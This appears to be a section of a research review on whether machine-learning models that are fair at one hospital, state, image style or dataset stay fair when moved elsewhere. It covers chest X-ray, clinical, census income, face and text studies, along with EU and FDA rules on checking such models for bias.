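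The rules on using sensitive data to detect bias already apply. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Its Article 4a lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. It extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, such as hospitals, and to developers and users of other AI systems. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also secure the sensitive data, keep other parties from accessing them, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The article does not require the newly covered organisations to look for bias.

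Because this article bans access by other parties, a hospital taking part in a test across several hospitals could not simply send its patients' ethnicity data to the developer. The easiest solution is probably for each hospital to run the frozen model itself and share only the totals for each group.

In the United States, the FDA's expectations for AI devices come largely from non-binding guidance. In January 2025, it published a draft on managing AI devices throughout their life cycle. In the draft, the FDA covers how developers should address bias and, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, expects them to validate performance across representative populations. MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that the FDA planned to issue a final version, and that developers must train their models on data that reflect the intended patients. That October, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI,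 surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

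## Results of transfer tests in medicine

Most of the evidence on whether a model stays fair at a new hospital comes from chest X-rays, because several hospitals have published large collections of them. In the most detailed study, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of models on X-rays from one Boston hospital and tested them on five other collections. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but a model's fairness in Boston poorly predicted its fairness elsewhere.

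### Fairness at the first hospital

The researchers trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, each for one of four tasks: detecting fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart, or recognising X-rays with no disease. They trained one network for each combination of task, attribute (age, race, sex, or race and sex together), training algorithm, algorithm setting and random seed, using six algorithms, 12 settings of each and three seeds. One algorithm was ordinary training. Four aim to make models fairer: two give more weight to small or poorly served groups, and two try to remove information about the attribute from the network's features. The sixth averages the network's weights over the course of training, which tends to make models more robust in general.

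The researchers measured the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients the model missed. They compared patients aged 18 to 40 with those aged 80 and over, Black with White patients, women with men, and Black women with White men. With ordinary training, the gap by age reached 30 percentage points. Gaps varied widely by type of image. In models that detect retinal damage in photographs of the eye, the miss rates of patients aged 18 to 40 and 60 to 80 differed by 43 points, while on skin images the gaps were under 2 points.

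Yang and colleagues then probed the networks to see how strongly each one encoded the attribute, and compared the result with the network's fairness gap. They left out networks with an AUROC below 0.7. Networks that encoded the attribute more strongly had larger gaps:

| Task | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| No disease | Age | 0.82 |
| No disease | Race and sex | 0.81 |
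| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

The fairness methods worked well on new patients from the same hospital. In detecting an enlarged heart, ordinary networks had a gap of about 20 points between the youngest and oldest groups. Some networks trained with fairness methods closed this gap with a similar AUROC.

In the "no disease" task, networks with smaller gaps in error rates between groups tended to have larger differences in calibration, as expected from the theorems on equalized odds. The correlation was −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race. A hospital that relied on the risk scores themselves might therefore prefer a network with a larger gap in error rates.

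### Fairness at the other sites

The other five collections differ from the Boston one in many ways at once, including how common each disease is:

| Collection | Place | Images | Records race | Collapsed lung | No disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (source) | Boston | 357,167 | Yes | 3.4% | 39.8% |
| CheXpert | Stanford, California | 222,792 | Yes | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| NIH | Bethesda, Maryland | 112,120 | No | 4.7% | 53.8% |
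| SIIM | Bethesda, Maryland | 11,582 | No | 28.4% | No label |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | No | 0.3% | 34.9% |
| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 6,354 | No | 0.7% | 41.2% |

The researchers merged the five other datasets into a single target dataset. For each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, they checked whether the networks that did better in Boston also did better on the target. For overall AUROC, the correlation was high in all 16. For the fairness gap, it was negative in five combinations, so the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, it was positive but below 0.5. The fairness gap correlation was 0.98 for detecting fluid with age as the attribute, and −0.50 for detecting a collapsed lung with race and sex together.

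The worked example with groups A and B shows how such a reversal can happen. In the variant where the illness shows up less clearly in group B, the group-blind model finds 62% of ill people in group A and 42% in group B. A model that uses the group to lower the cut-off for group B by 0.5 finds 62% in both, so it looks fair. If a new hospital has a better device that shows the illness equally clearly in both groups, the group-blind model finds 62% in each. The other model still applies the lower cut-off, so it finds 62% in group A and 79% in group B. That is a gap of 17 points, so a developer who chose the model that was fairer at the first hospital would have chosen the less fair one for the new hospital.

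Developers usually have to choose a model before they have any data from the target population. Yang and colleagues therefore compared eight rules for choosing one using only source data. They considered only networks whose AUROC was within about 5% of the best ordinary network's. They applied each rule in 42 settings, each a combination of an outside collection, a task and an attribute. In each setting, they measured how much larger the chosen network's gap was than the smallest gap among the candidates. Choosing the network that encoded the attribute least gave smaller gaps on average than choosing the network with the smallest gap on the source data from Boston. When the researchers compared training algorithms, one of the two that hide the attribute did best.

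### How far to trust these results

The correlations between encoding and unfairness do not prove that the networks relied on race, sex or age. An algorithm that weakens encoding also changes other things about a network, and any of those changes could narrow the gap. Still, the correlations are better evidence than a probe of a single model, because some of the algorithms changed the encoding on purpose, as shortcut testing does. The study is also smaller than the figure of 3,456 suggests, since each correlation in the table above rests on only about 25 to 35 data points, judging by the reported p-values.

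Yang and colleagues chose a new cut-off for each dataset instead of keeping the Boston cut-offs. They used the one with the best F1 score, a measure that balances the share of ill people found against the share of flagged people who are ill. The cut-off that gives the best F1 score depends on how common the disease is, and a collapsed lung is almost 100 times as common in SIIM as in PadChest. The results therefore do not show how large the gaps would be at a hospital that kept the original cut-off.

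Merging the collections also makes age gaps harder to interpret, because their patients differ so much in age. The NIH collection supplies about 39% of the target's images of people aged 18 to 40 but only about 1% of those of people aged 80 and over. If a network does worse on NIH images for some technical reason, such as how that hospital processes or labels them, the merged data will show a gap between age groups even if the network performs equally well for all ages within each hospital.

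The 42 settings avoid this problem by keeping the collections apart, but some of them contain very few ill patients. A collapsed lung appears in about 44 of the Hanoi images. If the condition is about equally common at all ages there, only two or three of those images come from people aged 80 and over, far too few to measure a miss rate. Only CheXpert records race, so just eight of the 42 settings involve it, alone or combined with sex, and all eight come from one hospital.

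The study reports a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ for the advantage of choosing a model by its encoding rather than by its gap in Boston. A rank-sum test on 42 settings cannot produce a value that small, however large the difference. The researchers appear to have applied the test to 1,000 random resamples of their data, and more resamples would have made the p-value even smaller without adding evidence. The advantage may well be real, but the p-value greatly overstates how certain it is.

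The network that encodes age least may also have discarded useful information, since enlarged hearts are more common in older people. Yang and colleagues accept this and say that whoever deploys a model should decide whether it may use race or age as a stand-in for unrecorded causes. Their finding that fairness at one hospital does not reliably predict fairness at another is better supported than their rule for choosing a model, because a few clear reversals are enough to establish the finding.

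### Does removing race help?

In research published in June 2026, however, Kim and colleagues removed race from the frozen features of foundation models and found that AUROC hardly changed. The AUROC gap between racial groups went from 0.071 to 0.070. This seems to be evidence against the idea that encoding race made these models unfair, since removing it should then have narrowed the gap more.

One reason for the difference is that the studies measured different gaps. Yang and colleagues compared miss rates at a cut-off, whereas Kim and colleagues tested how removal affected AUROC, which can stay the same when reliance on race shifts one group's scores up or down. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* found racial gaps in false-positive rate but not in AUROC on MIMIC-CXR, and the same pattern on CheXpert. The gap in false-positive rate was significant in 107 of the 117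 models on MIMIC-CXR and in 54 on CheXpert, where it was typically six false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. Another 299 models showed the same pattern, including some built on networks trained on racially balanced data. This was not a transfer test, because both hospitals appear to have contributed training images.

A more direct check is to remove demographic information from frozen features and then measure errors at a fixed cut-off. Askari and Golnari (2026) did this with X-rays from CheXpert in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*. Removing the linear traces of sex, race and age together narrowed the gap between age groups in how often a model called ill patients healthy, even though the network itself stayed frozen. But this result is about age, which mattered much more than race to the predictions in Kim and colleagues' study, so it does not settle what removing race would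 do.

It probably also matters whether the network is frozen. Yang and colleagues trained whole networks to detect disease, so training could build features that mix signs of disease with signs of race wherever the mixture helped. Kim and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on fixed features, so it could use those features but not create new ones. They also removed only the linear trace of race, while some of the networks in the 2024 study were trained to hide the attribute. In one trial, Kim and colleagues partly retrained the foundation model RAD-DINO, and its features collapsed into far fewer independent directions. They leave open how retraining affects reliance on race, so hospitals that retrain a foundation model on their own records cannot assume that race will matter as little as it did in the frozen models.

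Part of the AUROC gap may remain whatever method is used to remove race. Kim and colleagues calculated the gap by taking the difference between the best and worst of four racial groups for each finding, then averaging these differences. Chance alone makes such a difference larger than zero, especially when some groups are small. Averaged over findings, the AUROC of each racial group was between 0.752 and 0.767, so overall performance was not much worse for any one group.

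The two studies also differed in where they tested their classifiers. Kim and colleagues trained and tested theirs on MIMIC-CXR. In a limited check on CheXpert Plus, an expanded version of the Stanford collection, removing race again had almost no effect and a race gap remained. Neither result shows what happens to a classifier trained in one city and used in another. Removing race might make no difference at the first hospital but help at a second where the link between race and disease differs.

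The two studies' measurements can all be correct, although their explanations compete. Yang and colleagues attribute much of the unfairness to demographic shortcuts, while Kim and colleagues attribute it to differences between groups in how common the findings are and how they look. As evidence, Kim and colleagues point out that the model whose predictions depended least on race had one of the largest race gaps (0.083), and one of the two that depended on it most had the smallest (0.056).

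In the 2024 study, Yang and colleagues also resampled their test patients so that the groups matched in demographic mix and disease rates. Some gaps shrank, including the race gap in the "no disease" task, but others remained significant, so unequal disease rates explain only part of the unfairness. Nobody has yet removed race from both frozen and fully trained networks and compared the error rates at several hospitals. That experiment would show how much of the remaining unfairness is due to reliance on race.

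*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of building a disease classifier on RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray foundation model that was kept frozen. The most flexible classifier, which combined features from several layers, was the most accurate for all eight findings. For pneumonia, its AUROC was 0.855, compared with 0.791 for a simple linear layer. It also encoded race most strongly, but its performance gaps between groups were larger for some findings and smaller for others.

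The researchers then varied which layers the classifier could use. A probe predicted race with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88 from early layers alone and about 0.95 from late layers alone. But classifiers limited to early layers had some of the largest differences between groups, which is evidence against a simple rule that weaker encoding of race makes a model fairer. Gupta and colleagues measured fairness only by AUROC and used only MIMIC-CXR, so their results do not contradict the 2024 findings on miss rates or show which classifier would be fairest at another hospital.

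### An earlier comparison of fairness methods

*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) had already found little benefit from fairness methods. It compared ordinary training with ten methods meant to make models fairer or more robust, using more than 7,000 models trained on ten sets of medical images. The tests on new data used two pairs of datasets. One pair was CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and the other was two sets of brain scans from an Alzheimer's study, made with scanners of different magnetic strength.

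They ranked the methods by overall AUROC, the AUROC of the worst-served group, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups. No method was significantly better than ordinary training on any of these measures, on familiar or new data. Some methods that ranked above ordinary training on familiar data ranked below it on new data. The method with the best average rank for the worst-served group was a general robustness technique that does not use race or sex. It tended to improve results for every group, but it sometimes widened the gap between them.

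This result may not contradict the 2024 study, in which hiding the attribute gave the smallest average gap at outside sites. Zong and colleagues measured gaps in AUROC, and their test was unlikely to detect a modest benefit on new data because it used only two pairs of datasets, and one of the brain-scan sets contained just 110 scans. We can fairly conclude that no method had a large and consistent advantage, but not that none of them helps.

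### A foundation model on outside X-rays

CheXzero is a foundation model trained on the X-rays and radiologists' reports in MIMIC-CXR, without a list of diagnoses. A model trained this way might pick up fewer human biases than one trained on labels. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested CheXzero on four outside collections: CheXpert, NIH, PadChest and VinDr.

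On MIMIC-CXR, the model was more likely to call ill patients healthy if they were female, aged 18 to 40, or Black, and the rate was higher still for Black women. The unfairness carried over in this case, as the researchers found consistent disparities on CheXpert, NIH and VinDr. This fits the 2024 results, in which the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere had a correlation of at least 0.5 for about half of the combinations of task and attribute.

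The researchers also compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 X-rays from CheXpert. The model detected three findings about as well as the radiologists or better, with AUROCs of 0.917 to 0.938, but its miss rates differed more between groups than the radiologists' did. The evidence on race is limited, however. If these X-rays had the same racial mix as CheXpert as a whole, only about 36 would be from Black patients, and fewer would show any given finding.

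The Spanish data allowed a broader test, with 48 findings that the model had never been trained to label. The model's miss rates for women and men differed by more than 5 points for 31 of these findings, and its miss rates for patients aged 18 to 40 and patients over 80 differed by more than 20 points for 45. The largest gap by sex, 24.1 points, was for multiple nodules in the lungs. The reported confidence interval of 22.5 to 26.0 cannot be right as a measure of that gap's uncertainty, because only 102 images showed multiple nodules. Even if half of them came from women, the margin of error would be more than 10 points either way. Chance could therefore account for many of the smaller gaps by sex. The gaps by age are harder to attribute to chance because they are large and appear for nearly every finding, although few young patients have most of these conditions.

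Tests of X-ray models by race repeatedly use data from the same two hospitals, because MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert are the only two of these collections that record race. *CIPHER* (2026), for example, trains a model on 14,138 images from CheXpert Plus and tests it on 8,347 from MIMIC-CXR. But pleural effusion is less common among Black than White patients in both datasets, so a good result would be only weak evidence that the model would stay fair in a population without that difference.

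### Opioid use among US veterans

Health records raise the same problem as images. Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (*Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, 2025) tested a model that predicts which surgical patients will still be getting opioid prescriptions three to six months after their operation. The model, a form of logistic regression, was trained on patients at Stanford. The researchers ran it unchanged on 397,150 patients of the Veterans Health Administration, the US health service for military veterans. Prolonged opioid use was much more common there (34.3%) than at Stanford (14.7%).

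The model's AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.70. At Stanford, the researchers had found no differences between groups. Among veterans they found several:

| Veterans compared | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hispanic / non-Hispanic | 0.68 / 0.70 |
| No opioids in the year before surgery / some | 0.68 / 0.63 |
| With depression / without | 0.68 / 0.69 |
| Mild other illness / severe | 0.71 / 0.69 |

All of these differences were statistically significant, but moving the model to veterans may not have caused them. About 136,000 of the veterans had prolonged opioid use, enough to detect a difference of 0.01. The Stanford test included only about 1,200 such patients, so it could easily have missed an existing difference of 0.02 between Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients.

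The largest gap was between patients with and without earlier opioid prescriptions. It would not have appeared in results broken down only by race, ethnicity and sex. The model underestimated the risk of many veterans who had taken opioids before, so a doctor who relied on the scores could have left some of them without extra support.

Naderalvojoud and colleagues went on to ask whether the model's predictions would be useful to doctors. They used *net benefit*, which rewards a model for each true positive and penalises it for each false positive. If $n$ is the number of patients and $t$ is the risk above which a doctor would act,

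$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \cdot \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

A model is worth using if its net benefit is higher than that of acting on every patient or on none. The formula gives a net benefit of zero for acting on everyone exactly when $t$ equals the share of patients with the outcome, whatever the model predicts. For patients with earlier prescriptions, the researchers found that the risk at which acting on everyone stops being worthwhile rose from about 20% at Stanford to about 50% among veterans. This rise shows only that prolonged use was more common among these veterans, although the researchers interpret it as a sign that the model had become less useful for them.

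There is better evidence that the model worked poorly for patients with earlier prescriptions. When the researchers retrained it on veterans' data, its net benefit for these patients nearly doubled, and its overall AUROC rose to 0.82. The difference in AUROC between patients with and without earlier prescriptions remained, so the change of population cannot have been its only cause.

The choice of algorithm also affected which groups the model served less well. The researchers repeated the test with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Among veterans, XGBoost had wider gaps than logistic regression by gender and obesity, and narrower gaps by ethnicity and depression. The two methods had similar gaps by race and by earlier opioid use.

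### Tests in which fairness held up

Some outside tests have found no clear difference between groups. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* evaluated models that predict outcomes for patients with lung cancer. On outside patients, the models that sort patients into categories performed equally well across self-reported race and sex. A separate model of survival time ordered pairs of patients correctly 68% of the time for Black patients and 63% for White patients, a difference that was not statistically significant.

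The lung cancer models' performance varied more between centres than between the sexes. On a test set drawn from several centres, the true-positive rate for predicting whether treatment would control the cancer was 96% at one centre and 63% at another, while the rates for men and women did not differ significantly. If some centres treat more patients of one race, such a difference would also produce a racial gap across the whole health system, even if the model performed equally well for all races within each centre.

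Differences in performance between groups can also stay much the same when a model is used at a new institution. *An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction* describes a model that uses chest CT scans to find patients whose hearts pump too weakly. On 8,110 cases from an outside institution, 1,415 of them abnormal, the model had an AUROC of 0.762. It did better for men than for women and, among age groups, best for people aged 65 and over, a pattern similar to the one at the original institution. These comparisons again used AUROC, which might not reveal a new gap in miss rates.

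## Results of transfer tests on income, face and text data

Only two of the chest X-ray collections record race, so researchers have few places to test an X-ray model by race. Census data offer many more, because the US Census Bureau asks people in every state the same questions every year, including their race, sex and age. Researchers can therefore train a model in one state and test it in all the others. The model can also use recorded race as an input, whereas an X-ray model has to infer it.

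### Income models in other states

For years, researchers tested fairness methods mainly on UCI Adult, a dataset from a 1994 survey, by predicting who earned more than $50,000. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) showed that this was an odd test of fairness, because about 88% of Black people and 89% of women earned less than that in 1994. A standard model was right for 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women, compared with 85% of everyone, largely because "no" was usually the correct answer for these groups.

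Ding and colleagues replaced the UCI Adult dataset with Folktables, a set of five prediction tasks built from a much larger census survey. The data cover all 50 states and Puerto Rico for each year from 2014 to 2018. The income task keeps Adult's $50,000 threshold and has ten inputs, including race, sex and age. Its 2018 data cover about 1.66 million people.

In their transfer test, they trained a model made of many small decision trees on data from one state and ran it on the other 49. They measured the demographic parity gap, which here is the difference between the shares of White and Black people predicted to earn more than $50,000. This gap was 17.7 percentage points for a model trained on the whole country. When they moved models between states, both accuracy and the gap varied substantially, and either could get better or worse.

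A change in this gap is weak evidence that a model relies on race, because even a perfect model's gap would vary between states as incomes do. A test for reliance would compare models trained with and without the race column in the same states.

A different racial mix cannot explain the change either. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, write the share of a population that a model flags as

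$$P(\pi) = r_0 + \pi\,(r_1 - r_0),$$

where $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the shares it flags in two groups and $\pi$ is the second group's share of the population. In their example, a model flags 80% of one group and 40% of the other. It flags 60% of a population split evenly between them, and 44% if the second group makes up nine tenths. The gap is 40 points in both cases. If the gap differs between two states, people within at least one of the groups must differ too, for instance in their jobs or education.

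### Whether repairs held in other states

Ding and colleagues also tested models that they had repaired to meet demographic parity. They gave each racial group its own cut-off, chosen so that the model flagged the same share of each group in the model's home state. In other states, the repaired models often flagged unequal shares again.

Such a repair can do harm in a new population. Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for White people and −0.5 for Black people. A single cut-off of 0.25 flags 40% of White people and 23% of Black people. Lowering the cut-off for Black people to −0.25 closes the gap. Now suppose that in another state the mean is 0 for both groups. The repaired model flags 40% of White people and 60% of Black people there, while the single cut-off would have flagged 40% of each. The repaired model uses race to correct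 for a difference in scores that doesn't exist in the second state.

How much a repair helps or harms also depends on the state. Separate cut-offs reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in some states and by nearly five in others. When Ding and colleagues trained and repaired a separate model for each state, overall accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 79.2% for a single repaired national model. Both approaches left almost no gap nationwide.

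Repairs without separate cut-offs can fail in the same way. In *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, An, Ding and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict income in California without encoding gender in its internal features. The network was fair by equalized odds in California but not in other states.

The clearest figures come from a different Folktables task, predicting whether someone on a low income has public health insurance. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) compared an ordinary linear classifier with several repaired ones. In each of 100 runs, the researchers trained the classifiers on 20,000 Californians and tested them on 5,000 people from each of eight states. One repair enforced equal opportunity among five racial groups during training.

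The table gives the lowest group's true-positive rate divided by the highest group's, averaged over the runs, so 1 would mean equal rates. It also gives the number of runs in which the groups' rates differed significantly.

| Tested in | Ratio, no repair | Ratio, repaired | Runs with a significant difference, no repair | Runs with a significant difference, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.74 | 0.78 | 21 | 6 |
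| Arizona | 0.73 | 0.75 | 14 | 10 |
| Illinois | 0.75 | 0.75 | 22 | 10 |
| Florida | 0.70 | 0.70 | 10 | 12 |
| New York | 0.79 | 0.77 | 3 | 13 |
| Texas | 0.75 | 0.72 | 5 | 13 |
| Georgia | 0.77 | 0.75 | 7 | 22 |
| Massachusetts | 0.76 | 0.69 | 6 | 35 |

The repair worked in California and helped a little in Arizona, but it did more harm than good in Massachusetts and Georgia. A developer who tested it only on Californians would not have discovered this.

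The ratios overstate the differences between groups, because the lowest and highest rates among five groups will differ somewhat by chance. In New York, the unrepaired classifier had a ratio of 0.79, but its rates differed significantly in only three runs, fewer than the roughly five expected by chance. It is therefore more useful to compare the repaired and unrepaired classifiers, which the researchers tested on the same people.

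The paper's own method, which penalises differences between the groups' losses during training, had the best ratio in all eight states (0.79 to 0.84), but its F1 score was the lowest of the methods in Texas, Florida and Georgia. Unlike the other five states, those three had not expanded Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, so the same person might have public insurance in California and none in Texas. This difference probably explains some of the lost performance, and no fairness repair based on Californian data could have corrected for it.

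Taturyan and colleagues trained income models in California and tested them in 11 other states. With two standard repairs, the models predicted that a smaller share of people earned more than $50,000 in states with a larger share of White residents. They call this a geographic bias, and their own method kept the predicted share closer to a fixed target. But if fewer people in those states do earn that much, a lower share is correct, so a model that predicts the same share everywhere is more stable but not necessarily fairer.

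### From 2014 to 2018

A model's fairness seems to change less over time than across states. Ding and colleagues trained an income model on national data from 2014 and tested it on each year up to 2018. Its accuracy fell slightly, but the demographic parity gap between White and Black people stayed almost the same. This was also true of models they had adjusted for fairness in three ways.

Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, saw less stability when they looked at states separately. They trained a classifier on a state's 2014 data, reused it on the same state's 2018 data, and compared men with women. They found that accuracy can fall while the demographic parity gap grows.

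The two results can both be true, because gaps that grow in some states and shrink in others can cancel out in a national figure. The studies also compared different groups and used different kinds of models. A hospital or lender that works in one state should give more weight to the state-level result.

Chen and colleagues mainly derived mathematical limits on how much a gap can grow, but they also measured what had changed in the data. Between states, the inputs differed most, and race differed more than any other input. Between 2014 and 2018, the main change was in how many people earned more than $50,000. Inflation would have this effect, because the threshold stayed fixed while wages rose. As in the worked example with swapped prevalences, such a change leaves a model's true-positive and false-positive rates the same. But it changes the share of each group that the model flags, so demographic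 parity can get worse while equalized odds does not.

Neither study shows whether the models relied on race or sex. An experiment in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) comes closer. The researchers trained a model on Californian data from 2014, applied it to other states' data from 2018, and calculated how much each input contributed to each prediction. They then tested how well a second model could tell the new people from the original ones using these contributions. The second model's AUROC was below 0.70 for every state, so the contributions had changed only moderately, but it was higher for Puerto Rico. Race and marital status accounted for much of the change in the states, and citizenship for much of it in Puerto Rico.

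An input can contribute to a prediction only if the model uses it, so this is evidence that the model relies on race, but not that it is unfair. The contributions of race would change in any state with a different racial mix, even if the model made no more errors there. But the method needs no outcomes from the new state, so an evaluator can use it before anyone knows which predictions were wrong.

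### Faces

People can usually see race and gender in a photograph, though they cannot see race in an X-ray. A photograph also has no race or gender column to delete. An and colleagues trained networks to recognise gender in one collection of faces, UTKFace, and tested them on another, FairFace, whose images come from different sources. The table gives the fairness gap between two racial groups, which is the average of the gaps in true-positive and true-negative rate, in percentage points.

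| Training method | Gap on UTKFace | Gap on FairFace | Accuracy on FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.8 | 9.9 | 74.5% |
| Hiding race | 2.4 | 9.8 | 74.4% |
| Hiding race, with self-training | 2.2 | 9.3 | 83.9% |
| Hiding race, with balanced self-training | 2.6 | 5.7 | 85.5% |

Hiding race halved the gap on the original dataset, UTKFace, but made no difference on the new one, FairFace. All the networks were also much less accurate on FairFace than on UTKFace, where the ordinary network was right 92.9% of the time.

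In *self-training*, the network labels images from the new collection itself, without seeing the correct labels, then learns to give the same answers for distorted versions, such as ones with changed colours. This raised accuracy by more than nine points but hardly narrowed the gap. An and colleagues' balanced version, which gives more weight to groups with few confident predictions, narrowed the gap by about 40%. It requires images from the target population and a record of each person's race, but not the correct labels.

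These results do not show that the networks relied on race. Race hidden from a network's features on UTKFace may not stay hidden on FairFace, so the failed repair is consistent with reliance on race. It is equally consistent with the FairFace images being harder to classify for one group.

An experiment with computer-generated shapes supports the second explanation. An and colleagues trained networks to recognise an object's shape and treated its colour as the protected attribute. A network trained to hide colour stayed fair when only the link between colour and shape changed, but became unfair when the new images showed objects of a size absent from the training images. Real faces differ in many more ways than size, but the experiment suggests that hiding an attribute preserves fairness when the attribute's link to the label changes, and not when the images are unfamiliar.

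*Face4FairShifts* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests transfer across much larger differences in appearance, using 100,000 faces in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. At least three people labelled each image for gender, race, age and other visible traits. The race label therefore records how a face looks to others, whereas in many medical datasets patients report their own race. For cartoons, the label also reflects how the artist drew the character.

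The paper distinguishes five kinds of shift. The source and target can differ in

- what the images look like;
- how common the outcome is;
- the mix of groups;
- how the image relates to the outcome;
- how the protected attribute relates to the outcome.

The dataset is designed mainly to combine the first and last of these. For example, the link between gender and looking elderly differs between cartoons and photographs.

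Lin and colleagues tested six methods intended to keep models fair or robust on new kinds of data, using the task of classifying faces as elderly or not. They trained each model on three of the four styles and tested it on the fourth, then averaged the results after using each style as the test set. For comparison, they trained five other fairness methods on a mixture of all four styles. The table shows demographic parity gaps in percentage points.

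| | Women and men | Black people and others |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, every style in training | 7.1 to 9.2 | 14.3 to 15.5 |
| Smallest gap, new style | 12.5 | 16.0 |
| Accuracy, every style in training | 74.5% to 79.3% | 73.5% to 76.4% |
| Accuracy, new style | 74.6% to 82.3% | 69.1% to 74.5% |

On a new style, even the best method had a larger gender gap than any method had on familiar styles. Accuracy was about as high or higher, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed this. The race gap was already large and grew only slightly.

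The two tests used different methods, so some of the growth in the gender gap may come from the methods rather than the new style. The six methods tested on new styles also did not include ordinary training, so the results cannot show whether any of them made the models fairer than ordinary training would have. The safer conclusion is that none of the six came close to removing the gap.

The study does not test whether the model relies on race or gender, and its demographic parity gaps depend partly on how many people in each group are elderly. It also reports equalized odds, which avoids this second problem. On new styles, the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates added up to 13 to 15 points by gender and 15 to 18 points by race. These differences in error rates are real, but they may arise because one group's faces are harder to judge in an unfamiliar style, not because the model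 relies on race or gender.

### Text

A text may reveal a person's gender or religion through a pronoun, a first name or the mention of a women's college. In *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues trained classifiers to predict people's occupations from nearly 400,000 online biographies. The more male-dominated an occupation was, the more likely the classifiers were to miss the women in it. Deleting names and pronouns narrowed the gaps between men and women but did not close them, so the classifiers had relied partly on those words, and the rest of the text probably contained proxies for gender.

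Text is easier to test with than images because an evaluator can change one word and leave everything else the same. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) did this in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* to test a model that detects abusive comments on Wikipedia. In the model's training data, the word "gay" appeared in about 3% of abusive comments but 0.5% of all comments, so the model learned to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse.

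To test whether a model for detecting abuse relied on identity words, researchers generated sentences from templates, so that each identity word appeared equally often in abusive and harmless sentences. The model gave some harmless sentences high abuse scores just because they contained a word such as "gay". This is direct evidence of reliance, since sentences from the same template differ only in the identity word. It is stronger evidence than the census and face studies provide, because a changed gap in those studies could have several causes. But template sentences are short and artificial, so the test does not show how often the model would make this mistake on real comments from another website.

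Most text classifiers now start from a language model that someone else has trained. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether the bias of that model predicts how it will behave in later tasks. They *fine-tuned* a language model (trained it further on data for a particular task) to recognise occupations and abusive comments. Reducing the model's bias before fine-tuning did little to make the final classifiers fairer. Bias in the fine-tuning data explained much more of the difference in fairness between them.

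Results seem to differ when a developer only prompts the model, meaning gives it written instructions. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) compared language models' biases before and after prompting. The correlation between the two was at least 0.94 for gender, in a task where the model works out whom a pronoun refers to, and at least 0.69 for religion, in question answering.

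The difference makes sense because fine-tuning changes a model's weights to fit new data and prompting does not. A bias measured in the original model is a reasonable warning for someone who plans to prompt it. After fine-tuning, the developer needs to measure bias again on the new task, because the new data may have weakened the old link between gender and occupation or introduced another.

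## Finding out why a fairness gap changed

When a fairness gap changes after a model is moved to a new population, the evaluator needs to know the cause before choosing a remedy. A hospital can lower a cut-off that is too high, or replace a measurement that works badly for one group. Neither will help if the model infers race from a quirk of the old hospital's equipment. The evaluator can easily see which group's results changed, but finding out why requires assumptions about how the data were generated.

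### Which group's results changed

Yang and colleagues split the gap on the target into the gap that already existed on the source and the change in each group's results. For an error rate in women and men,

$$G_T = G_S + \Delta_{\text{women}} - \Delta_{\text{men}},$$

where $G_T$ and $G_S$ are the gaps on the target and the source (the rate for women minus the rate for men), and each $\Delta$ is a group's rate on the target minus its rate on the source.

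Their example is a model trained on CheXpert to recognise X-rays with no disease, then moved to MIMIC-CXR. A false positive here is an ill patient whom the model calls healthy. On CheXpert, the false-positive rate was almost the same for women and men, with a non-significant gap of −0.1 percentage points. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, and the reported gap was 3.2 points. The model got worse for both sexes, but the gap grew because the increase was larger for women.

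These figures don't add up, since −0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 is 3.0, not 3.2. Rounding could explain the difference only if every figure had been rounded by close to the maximum amount. If the source gap were +0.1, the sum would be exactly 3.2, so the minus sign may be a mistake. Signs are easy to confuse because the published formula subtracts the target from the source for each group, which makes an increase in errors negative.

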